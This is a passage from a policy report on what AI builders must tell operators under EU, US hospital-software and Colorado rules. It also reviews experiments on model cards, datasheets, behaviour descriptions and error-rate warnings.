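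None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, says stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, instead of August 2, 2026. Those built into products have until August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their builders change the design significantly, so many operators may wait even longer.

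Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the delay was partly because companies wanted technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. This is a reasonable argument for delaying requirements such as accuracy testing, where builders need to know which method will satisfy an inspector. It is a weaker argument for delaying instructions for use, because a builder does not need a standard to write down the failures it has already seen.

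### General-purpose models in Europe

An integrator can't write good instructions unless the company that trained the model shares what it knows. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires builders of general-purpose models to prepare documentation for integrators and keep it up to date. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its licence, the format and maximum length of its inputs, and where its training data came from.

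The annex has no item for test results or known failures. Article 53 itself is broader and requires the documentation to give integrators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and to help them meet their own legal duties. An integrator could argue that it needs the model's test results to state its product's expected accuracy. But a builder could dispute how much detail a "good understanding" takes, and the article lets it protect trade secrets. Punzi and colleagues point out that integrators are entitled to only part of the technical documentation, and the test results and known failures they need most are what they may not get.

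The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that builders can sign to show how they comply. Its model documentation form marks whether each item goes to integrators or only to the authorities. Integrators receive information about uses, licences and types of training data, but only the authorities receive the reasoning behind the training process. The form has no section for test results. Under intended uses, a builder may describe either what the model is for or which uses are restricted, so it can fill in the form without listing any job the model does badly.

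Under the code, integrators can ask for more information about a model's capabilities and limitations, and a builder that has signed should normally answer within 14 days. This is closer to the conversation in a hospital handover than a one-way document is. Only integrators can ask, so the Ohio emergency call centre, which bought a finished translation tool, would have had to go through its vendor.

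Article 53 exempts most models released under a free and open licence, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act. The exemption spares volunteers a lot of paperwork, and anyone can test a model they have downloaded. But it also covers many of the models on Hugging Face. A bank that built a hiring tool on an exempt model would have to write the full instructions required by Article 13, with no right under Article 53 to the builder's help.

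These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Omnibus did not postpone them or the start of enforcement in August 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which followed the negotiations. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models.

### Source attributes in US hospitals

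HTI-1 covers prediction tools in hospital record systems, such as sepsis alerts. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, sets the conditions that record software must meet for federal certification. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of them had it in 2021, so these conditions affect nearly every hospital.

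ONC issued the rule in January 2024. From the start of 2025, a vendor that supplied a prediction tool with its record system had to provide 31 "source attributes" for the tool. The vendor had to let users read them in plain language, on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

This list is more detailed on evaluation than the European ones. Vendors had to give separate accuracy and fairness results for data from the same source as the training data and for data from elsewhere. They also had to name whoever ran the tests on outside data. If there were no outside results, the record system had to show that the information was not available, so a hospital could tell that a test was missing.

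This rule would have required Epic to give outside results for its sepsis model or indicate that it had none. It might still not have revealed that alerts came too late, because vendors had to name only inputs such as demographic details, social circumstances and health assessments, not treatments such as antibiotics.

Vendors also had to keep the attributes current. If a vendor didn't, ONC could require a correction and eventually suspend or terminate the product's certification. That severe penalty would also hurt the hospitals that depend on the software, so ONC might have been reluctant to use it.

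The rule applied only to tools that record vendors supplied themselves, not to those that a hospital bought from someone else. In a letter that ONC quotes, the vendors called it "simply unacceptable" to regulate them and not the many other technology companies in the field. The complaint seems fair, but a wider rule would have addressed it just as well as a repeal would. ONC replied that it did not have the legal authority to widen the rule.

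### The repeal

ONC proposed the repeal in the Federal Register (2025) on December 29. It argued that the source attributes burdened vendors, held back innovation and had produced no visible benefit. It also cited a January 2025 executive order that required agencies to review AI policies adopted under the previous administration.

The California Attorney General (2026) noted in a letter that the proposal would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria, and compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. ONC's final rule of October 26 removed only 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 unchanged, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule still ended the source attributes, along with a requirement that vendors manage the risks of their prediction tools.

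The saving of $1.55 billion over an unlimited period, or about $108 million a year, is for the whole rule, not just source attributes.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the repeal. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, welcomed the final rule in general terms. Vendors might leave the existing pages in their software because deleting them takes work. But the pages could become misleading as the tools change, since vendors would have no duty to update them.

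### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have given operators more information than the law that replaced it. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, builders would have had to give operators documents covering foreseeable uses, known harmful or inappropriate uses, summaries of the training data, known discrimination risks and the system's limitations. A builder that discovered a discrimination risk would have had to tell operators and the state's attorney general within 90 days of the discovery, so the law would have covered risks that a builder learned about after a sale.

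The law never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. The state attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law until the state had written detailed rules or amended it, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The legislature passed a complete replacement on May 12, 2026, and the governor signed it two days later.

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. According to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), builders must tell operators about a tool's intended uses, its known limitations, the categories of data used to train it and how to use it properly. Builders no longer have to list harmful uses under a separate heading, though they might still mention one as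 a limitation. The new law also drops the impact assessments and risk-management programmes that the old one required (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*).

Liability rules could affect what builders write. If a tool leads to unlawful discrimination, the builder and the operator share liability according to fault, and the builder is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to in a contract. A builder therefore gains from stating clearly the limits on a tool's use. It could also gain from stating them too narrowly, for example by declaring a tool unsuitable for final decisions while knowing that most customers use it to make them. Because advertised uses count too, a builder could not easily promote a use in its sales material and rule it out in its instructions.

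Operators also have duties that may lead them to ask builders for more information. If a decision goes against someone, the operator must explain within 30 days what part the tool played. It must also offer a simple way to find out the tool's name, developer and version number (ArentFox Schiff, in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). A bank that does not know which version it is running would have to ask its vendor. The vendor might identify only its own product, not the general-purpose model inside it.

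Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company normally has 60 days to correct a violation before it faces a penalty, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay the law. As of late November, the law was still due to take effect on January 1, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

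### Burden and unread paperwork

Businesses object mainly to the cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many technology companies feared Colorado's first law would drive firms out of the state. The replacement law has not ended the dispute. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asks for at least twelve months between the publication of the final rules and the first duties taking effect. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind anyone later. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, want stronger rules.

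Crenshaw also complains that the state has not estimated what its rules would cost. This is a good point, and it applies to both sides, because without an estimate nobody can tell whether the burden is large. The Chamber's comments cover the whole law, including consumer notices and human review of decisions. Writing down known limitations for operators is probably one of the cheaper duties, because a builder that has tested its system already has most of the material. It costs more if the builder has to run new tests, as it might to fill in HTI-1's items on outside data.

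The vendors also objected that doctors and nurses have neither the time nor the technical background to read source attributes. This is plausible, since a nurse who gets a sepsis alert at night needs to know what to do with the patient, not which hospitals supplied the training data. But Nonalgorithmic, repeating a point from the public comments, argues that the information was meant mainly for the people who choose, buy and check a hospital's software, who could read it once on behalf of everyone else.

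Documentation also creates work for the operator. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, a review of health data policy, notes that under HTI-1 care providers are responsible for evaluating what the vendor discloses. A small hospital with nobody to turn the disclosed attributes into advice might have got little use from them.

The strongest reason for a legal duty is that operators can get some of this knowledge only from builders. A hospital can measure a tool's accuracy on its own patients, but it cannot work out which patients the vendor excluded from the training data or which failures the vendor found in its own tests. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and require them again with every model update. This could work well for a large hospital system that a vendor does not want to lose, but a rural hospital has less bargaining power.

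ONC argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for federal rules against discrimination. According to Nonalgorithmic, many prediction tools in record systems fall outside the FDA's review. For those tools, only the discrimination rules remain, and they do not require a vendor to disclose how often its tool misses a case.

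### Whether anyone supplied or used the information

HTI-1 is the best place to look for evidence because it was in force for nearly two years. In its proposal, ONC wrote that it had "no publicly available evidence indicating that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. ONC also knew of no published research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals choose or use AI, and no public evidence that they had led a hospital to remove a bad algorithm or test one on local data.

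This is a serious criticism, but a lack of evidence doesn't show that nobody used the attributes, which hospitals had had for less than a year. ONC cited reports that three large vendors had filed for 2024 to show that doctors use a different function, which merges lists of a patient's medications. Epic's customers alone had reconciled 66 million medications. Those reports could not have covered source attributes, which did not reach hospitals until 2025.

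The vendors' own systems might record how often someone opens the attributes, but ONC cited no such figures. A count of clicks could also miss the most important use, such as when a purchasing committee opens a page once, saves a copy and rejects the tool at its next meeting. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an online handbook, includes source attributes in a checklist for new clinical tools. It also asserts that several large academic medical centres adopted the format for their own AI governance. If that is right, some administrators did use the list, but the appendix gives no figures and does not name the centres.

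The original case for the rule was no better tested. ONC had predicted that the rule would save up to $3 billion over ten years through sepsis tools alone, assuming that hospitals with better information would choose more accurate tools. It then concluded that this assumption was wrong, but cited no study comparing what hospitals bought before and after the rule. Such a study would have been more informative than either the forecast or the lack of evidence of clicks.

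There is less evidence elsewhere. Europe's high-risk duties and Colorado's new law have not taken effect, so nobody can have measured compliance with them. Builders can give integrators the documentation for general-purpose models without publishing it, so Wan and colleagues' transparency index cannot show whether integrators received what Article 53 requires.

Regulators can also learn about a system from records of how it performs. Nonalgorithmic describes a US government pilot in which AI helps decide whether Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, will pay for certain treatments. Records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit show that the government sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The AI may have been set up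 to approve only clear cases and leave the others to people, so the extra 22% were not necessarily mistakes. But the figures show how much depended on human review, which nobody could have learned from a description written before the pilot.

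## Experiments on which documentation helps

The US rule on source attributes left little evidence of whether documentation works, but researchers have run some experiments, mostly in laboratories and online surveys. Some test whether builders write better documents, some whether readers notice more problems, and some whether readers make better decisions. An improvement in one of these does not guarantee an improvement in the next.

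### Getting builders to write more

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) began *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* by checking 132 model documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the original model card proposal. Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% described situations where people should not use the model.

A few of the documents were very good. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in pictures, warns that it may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects that are more than 20% hidden, and in dark lighting. A shop could check its own cameras against each of these limits. More often the information was vague, and 45 of the documents linked to an academic paper without summarising its main points.

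Encouraging people to write model cards seems to have had little effect alone. Hugging Face labels every model's introductory file "Model Card" and publishes training material on how to write one. Yet these files contained about as much information as the documentation of GitHub projects that never mentioned model cards.

Bhat and colleagues then built DocML, an add-on for the notebook software in which data scientists write and run their code. It lists the sections of a model card beside the code. Pointing at a heading brings up a short explanation of what belongs there, and links lead to good examples. DocML also connects sections to the code they describe and warns about empty sections when the writer exports the card.

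Sixteen people who had built and shared models tried two tasks of about 20 minutes each, eight with DocML and eight without. All of them first learned about the model card proposal. They then received an incomplete card that contradicted the code in three places. The first task was to choose a model and complete its card, and the second was to build a new model and update the card to match.

Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and none of the eight without it did. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. If the tool had no effect and three of the 16 people were going to write about ethics anyway, there would be a one in ten chance that all three were in the DocML group.

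DocML did not help people find mistakes. The group with it fixed 9 of a possible 24 contradictions, and the group without it fixed 10. A prompt can alert a writer to an empty section but not to a wrong sentence in a full one.

DocML was more useful for keeping copies consistent. Six of the eight people without it corrected the card but left the old text in the notebook. DocML keeps one text for both places, and six of the eight people who had it avoided the problem. Consistency matters for any document that has to stay current, but a one-hour laboratory study can't show whether people would still use the tool a year later, when they are short of time and nobody is watching.

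Software can also write some sections without the builder's help. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 639 had a section on environmental impact, and model-building software had apparently written 542 of those. Limitations sections, which still need a person to observe the model, appeared in 17.4% of the cards, while training sections appeared in 74.3%.

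### Getting readers to notice problems

A datasheet is a short document that describes a dataset, much as a model card describes a model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposed them, warns that they are not a complete solution to bias or harm and always take time to write.

Karen Boyd tested datasheets in a 2021 experiment with 23 machine learning engineers. According to Mishra's course slides, all but one of the engineers who received a datasheet opened it. They were more likely than the others to mention possible ethical problems with the data while they worked, and they relied heavily on the datasheet when working out the details of a problem.

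In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) studied ethical sensitivity, which she defines as engineers' propensity to notice, analyse and act on the aspects of their work that affect society. If this is the dataset study in Winecoff and Bogen's review, the datasheets seem to have helped with noticing these aspects but not with deciding what to do about them.

Nearly everyone opened the datasheet, which matters because a common objection to documentation is that nobody reads it. But people in an experiment have few other files to open and know that a researcher is interested in what they do, while an engineer at work may have dozens of files and a deadline.

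In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people about the model card for a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The ten who were experts in fields such as AI ethics and language technology all doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand a standard card or know how to act on it. One said model cards read more like the summary of an academic paper.

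Crisan and colleagues then built an interactive card. Readers could type in their own sentences and see the model's prediction, compare its accuracy on different groups of sentences, or upload their own data. The card displayed a warning when a group was too small for its result to be reliable. The interviews had shown the need for this warning when one expert first thought the model did well on a particular group, then noticed how few examples the figure was based on and changed their mind.

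The other 20 people were analysts who used such models at work but had no formal training in the subject. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read and understand than the standard one, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four complained of too much information.

The analysts were giving opinions about a card that their interviewers had designed, and they saw it second, after a demonstration, when they already knew the model. The new card also had less jargon and a better layout, so part of its appeal may have come from those changes rather than from interaction. Nobody checked whether the card helped the analysts predict the model's mistakes. Still, typing in a few sentences of one's own takes only minutes and is a small version of the local test that hospitals need for a sepsis model.

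### Descriptions of where the AI fails

A behaviour description is a short statement of how an AI system performs on a specific kind of case, for example that a spam filter wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails. It lets a user learn about a known failure mode in a few seconds.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people through a website for small paid jobs. Each person did one of three tasks: telling real hotel reviews from fake ones, sorting satellite images into ten types, or identifying birds from ten species. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answer to every item, and 25 saw the same answers with descriptions of the AI's behaviour. The researchers told everyone who saw the AI's answers that the AI was 90% accurate.

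The researchers wrote the AI's answers instead of using a real system, so that everyone would see the same number of mistakes, nearly all of them in two weak groups.

| | Ordinary items | First weak group | Second weak group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | All kinds | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | All kinds | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
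| Birds | All kinds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |
| Items per person | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Correct AI answers | 19 | 2 | 1 |

The AI was therefore right about 22 of the 30 items, or 73%. People in the description group saw an extra sentence beside each of the ten weak items, but not beside the other 20. The sentence described a weakness of the model, for example that it was 20% accurate on this type of item, or that it confused two classes 80% of the time.

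People with the AI and descriptions did significantly better than people working alone in two of the three tasks, by about 14 percentage points on the reviews and 8 on the birds. The groups did not differ significantly on the satellite images.

Those gains come from the AI and the descriptions together. An operator that already has an AI needs to know what the descriptions add, and the evidence for that is weaker. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the AI-only group and the description group in any task, though with about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit if there was one.

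The woodpecker photos are the best evidence that a description can help. The AI got four out of five of them wrong. People who saw only its answers did significantly worse than people working alone, so the AI's answers had led them to abandon answers they would otherwise have got right. People who also saw the description did significantly better than the AI-only group. The description had an obvious use, because someone who knows that the AI mixes up two birds also knows which other answer to consider.

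Descriptions also seemed to make people rely more on the AI for the 20 ordinary items, where it was nearly always right. On the ordinary reviews, the AI alone raised accuracy by about 14 points over no AI, and the AI with descriptions raised it by about 21. The pattern held in all three tasks, but the paper reports no significant difference between the two groups that had an AI. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more dependable when its errors fall into a few predictable groups.

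This second effect could be dangerous outside a laboratory. The researchers had invented every weak group, so a missing description meant that the AI could be trusted, but a builder knows only the failures it has found. If users learn to treat a missing description as a good sign, a partial list of weaknesses could make them less careful about undiscovered ones. An experiment could test this by leaving one weak group without a description.

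### Why the descriptions did not always help

People sorting satellite images got about 90% right without help, so they had little room to improve, and the AI they worked with was much less accurate. They spotted and corrected its mistakes about glaciers and golf courses without a description of its weaknesses. Describing an AI's weaknesses adds little when users can already see them, and an operator in that position might ask whether it needs the AI.

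In the hotel review task, overall accuracy rose, but not on the ten reviews that had descriptions. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong, since most people can't tell a fake review by reading it.

The descriptions contained enough information to act on. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed it on the other ten would have got 26 out of 30 right, or 87%, without any skill at judging reviews. People in the description group averaged about 70%, slightly less than if they had accepted every answer.

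An instruction such as "The AI is usually wrong about reviews this short, so choose the other answer" might have worked better than a percentage, though nobody tested that wording. The result fits the pattern among the Chicago interns, who passed on advice and tasks more successfully than facts.

Cabrera and colleagues designed their descriptions according to three principles:

- *Actionable*: the description should help the user decide whether to override the AI, and how.
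- *Simple*: it should be short and easy to remember, because earlier research found that too much detail about a model made people worse at detecting its errors.
- *Significant*: it should cover only behaviour that is common or has serious consequences, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time.

The principles come from earlier studies. The experiment did not compare descriptions that followed the principles with descriptions that broke them, so it supports them only indirectly, through the contrast between the woodpeckers and the reviews. The principles can also conflict. A complete list of the groups of inputs an AI handles poorly would help a user decide what to do in more cases, but it would soon stop being simple.

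Cabrera and colleagues argue that fixing a model's weakness is often difficult, because retraining to remove one fault can introduce others and the necessary data may be expensive or hard to find. In the meantime, a description of the weakness can protect users, and the builder can issue new descriptions when it updates the model.

Practice also seemed to matter. In the review task, people with descriptions started out about as accurate as those with only the AI, and their accuracy rose by roughly 18 points over the 30 items. If that pattern is real, a short test could underestimate the benefit of descriptions. However, Cabrera and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it is better treated as an idea for another study.

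Unlike model cards, the descriptions also appeared beside the items they applied to as people made each decision, so nobody had to remember them. For this to work in a real product, the software has to detect when a case belongs to a group the AI handles poorly. Counting the words in a review is easy, and a transcription tool could plausibly flag a long silence. Other cases, such as a patient with an unusual accent, may be harder to detect.

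The participants were not experts, their mistakes had no consequences for them, and they chose every answer from a fixed list. A radiologist might notice more of the AI's errors without help, or might be less willing to override it for fear of being blamed.

### Telling people how often the AI is wrong

Builders often know a system's overall error rate before they know which cases it gets wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether telling people that rate, or giving them an even vaguer warning, protects them from bad advice.

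In the first experiment, 175 university students imagined that they were doctors looking for a made-up disease. They saw pictures of tissue with dark and light cells and had to decide which colour was more common. For the first 60 samples, an AI suggested an answer. Before they started, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure.

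The AI misclassified 10 of the 60 samples, all of the same type, with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The students then classified 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its mistake. Two further experiments, with 198 and 243 adults recruited online, replaced the figures with a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. In both, the AI instead misclassified samples with 60% dark cells. The table gives the error rate on the type of sample the AI misclassified.

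| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | Warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

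In the first experiment, students who read "20% wrong" made about 1.3 errors on the ten misleading samples, compared with 2.9 for those who saw no error rate. This difference was significant only in the second half of the AI phase. All three groups did equally well on the other samples, so the warning did not make students reject good advice.

Vicente and Matute conclude that builders should emphasise the error rate rather than the accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the direct comparison does not support it, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The wording is easy to change, so a builder might as well state the error rate, but should not expect much from that change alone.

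The general warning had inconsistent effects. It roughly halved errors in the second experiment, but in the third, which repeated the design with an extra group, it made almost no difference while the AI was on. After the AI was turned off, people who had not seen the warning still did significantly worse than people who had never had an AI, but people who had seen it no longer did. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people. However, the two groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens that evidence.

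In the last row of the table, people who never had the AI made errors on 4% of these samples, while people who had both the AI and a warning about it made errors on 32%. The task was easy, and anyone who compared the colours could see the AI's mistake. A general warning that any AI can make mistakes did not offset the effect of a specific wrong answer printed above the picture.

A user can also know how often an AI is wrong without knowing when to expect an error. Of the three groups, the students who had received no figure followed the AI's bad advice most often, but their average estimate of its error rate afterwards was the most accurate, at 22% against a true rate of 17%.

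None of the groups learned which samples the AI got wrong. A fourth group could have read "The AI often misjudges samples in which the two colours are nearly equal, so check those yourself." Comparing this behaviour description with "20% wrong" would show whether a specific warning works better than a number. The results from these students and Cabrera's participants can't answer that question, because the tasks differed and Cabrera's descriptions appeared beside each item instead of once at the start.

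### Giving doctors more facts about a tool

In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tested information much closer to what a model card contains. They surveyed 420 American doctors in family and internal medicine between May 2023 and January 2024. Each doctor read about an imaginary patient and a decision aid called MedAssist.

The survey randomly varied three things. The decision was either whether to prescribe an antidepressant or whether to refer the patient for an assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. MedAssist either recommended doing so or did not. The description of the tool was either five or ten sentences long. The shorter version covered how to use the tool and which patient records it drew on. The longer version added where the tool's makers had developed and trained it, what data they had used, and its AUC, the same measure of discrimination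 that Epic reported for its sepsis model.

The extra five sentences did not significantly affect the doctors' confidence, how much they thought the tool had improved their care, or what they said they would do for the patient. Doctors given the longer version agreed slightly more with the statement "I am confident in this decision", by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

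This doesn't prove that doctors ignore documentation, because the added sentences gave only background facts, with no advice or failures to watch for. A doctor who learns the AUC still doesn't know whether the tool is reliable for the patient in front of her. The researchers also expected more information to raise confidence and tested their main outcomes only for a rise, although a good document about a poor tool should lower confidence.

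The survey also could not show whether information improved decisions. Neither recommendation was an error that an attentive doctor should have caught, so no response could be scored as right. The researchers invited 10,000 doctors, but only about 4% took part.

Kim and colleagues mention that in an earlier study of theirs, a slightly longer description did make patients more comfortable with such a tool. Patients and doctors may need different things, because a doctor deciding on a prescription has little time and can examine the patient, while the description may be the only information a patient has about the tool.

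### Trust is a poor substitute for decisions

Several of these studies asked people whether they trusted the AI or found it helpful. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that trust and reliance need separate measures. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what someone does with the AI's answer. People in a hurry may follow an AI they distrust, and people may ignore one they trust when a mistake would have serious consequences.

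The experiments support the distinction. Cabrera's participants rated the AI equally helpful and trustworthy with or without descriptions, and were equally willing to use it again, even though the descriptions changed how they handled the woodpeckers. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people rated their trust in medical AI at 6.2 out of 9 with the warning and 6.3 without it.

In all three of their experiments, people who followed more of the AI's bad advice also reported more trust in medical AI and rated the system as more helpful. Participants answered these questions at the end, so it is unclear whether trust led them to follow the advice or following it led them to report trust. Either way, a builder that asks customers whether its documents inspire confidence could get its best ratings from the people who make the most mistakes.

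Users' decisions are harder to measure with general-purpose models than with bird photos. A user may keep half of a drafted letter, rewrite the rest and ask for another version, so there is no single moment when the user accepts or rejects an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text survives into the final version, whether users check its sources, and whether they catch errors that researchers have planted. For a medical note-taking tool, one such measure would be the share of invented sentences that remain when the doctor signs the note.

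Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence so far on how often people rely too heavily on language models in practice. They attribute this partly to a lack of suitable measures. They argue for better research, and their paper contains no experiment on documentation.

### More downloads are not safer use

Liang and colleagues ran one experiment on Hugging Face itself. They chose 42 popular models that had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for them, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team added 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next week.

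They compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after it got a new card, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card. This is a difference-in-differences analysis. If downloads rise by 5% in the comparison group and 12% in the group with new cards, the estimated effect is 7 percentage points, because a 5% rise would probably have happened without the new cards.

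In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group, so the new cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is unconvincing because the holiday fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both batches, and should have reduced downloads in the comparison group as well. The second batch had only 16 models, so a sudden rise in interest in a few of them could have produced much of the increase.

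Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that people used the models more safely. The count includes both developers who chose a suitable model and developers who ignored the limitations section. It may also include programs that fetch the same model every time they run. A warning that works can also reduce downloads. If a hospital learned from a card that a model was unsuitable for medical notes, it would go elsewhere, and the card would count as a failure by this measure.

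The cards may also have lacked the most valuable information. The employee presumably had not trained most of the 42 models, so they could write down only what was public or quick to find out. The experiment therefore tested better presentation more than the transfer of a builder's private knowledge. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies that look at what happens after the download.

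### A trial with errors as the outcome

None of the studies described here measured whether the documents that builders give to operators affect errors or harm in real use. Cabrera's experiment and those of Vicente and Matute counted errors, but in artificial tasks with AI systems that the researchers had invented.

A suitable trial could resemble the I-PASS studies, with randomisation added. Researchers would randomly assign clinics about to adopt the same note-taking tool to receive either the builder's usual document or the same document with a few behaviour descriptions and advice added. A third group could get the usual document and a safer default setting, to test whether changing the product works better than changing the text. Researchers would first need to check the descriptions against local recordings, since a failure that is common in the builder's tests may be rare in a particular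 clinic.

Researchers could then ask doctors to review practice notes containing planted mistakes, such as a drug that nobody mentioned, and count how many the doctors miss. Suppose doctors miss 30% with the usual document and 20% with the descriptions. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 290 planted mistakes in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and more because each doctor reviews several notes. A few dozen doctors per group might be enough.

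Testing whether the descriptions reduce harm to patients would take a far larger trial. If one in 100 real notes contained a harmful error after the doctor had signed it, and the descriptions prevented 30% of those errors, the researchers would need about 15,000 notes in each group to detect the difference. Someone would also have to compare every note with what was said in the consultation, which is impossible if the tool does not keep the recording, as Nabla's does not by default.
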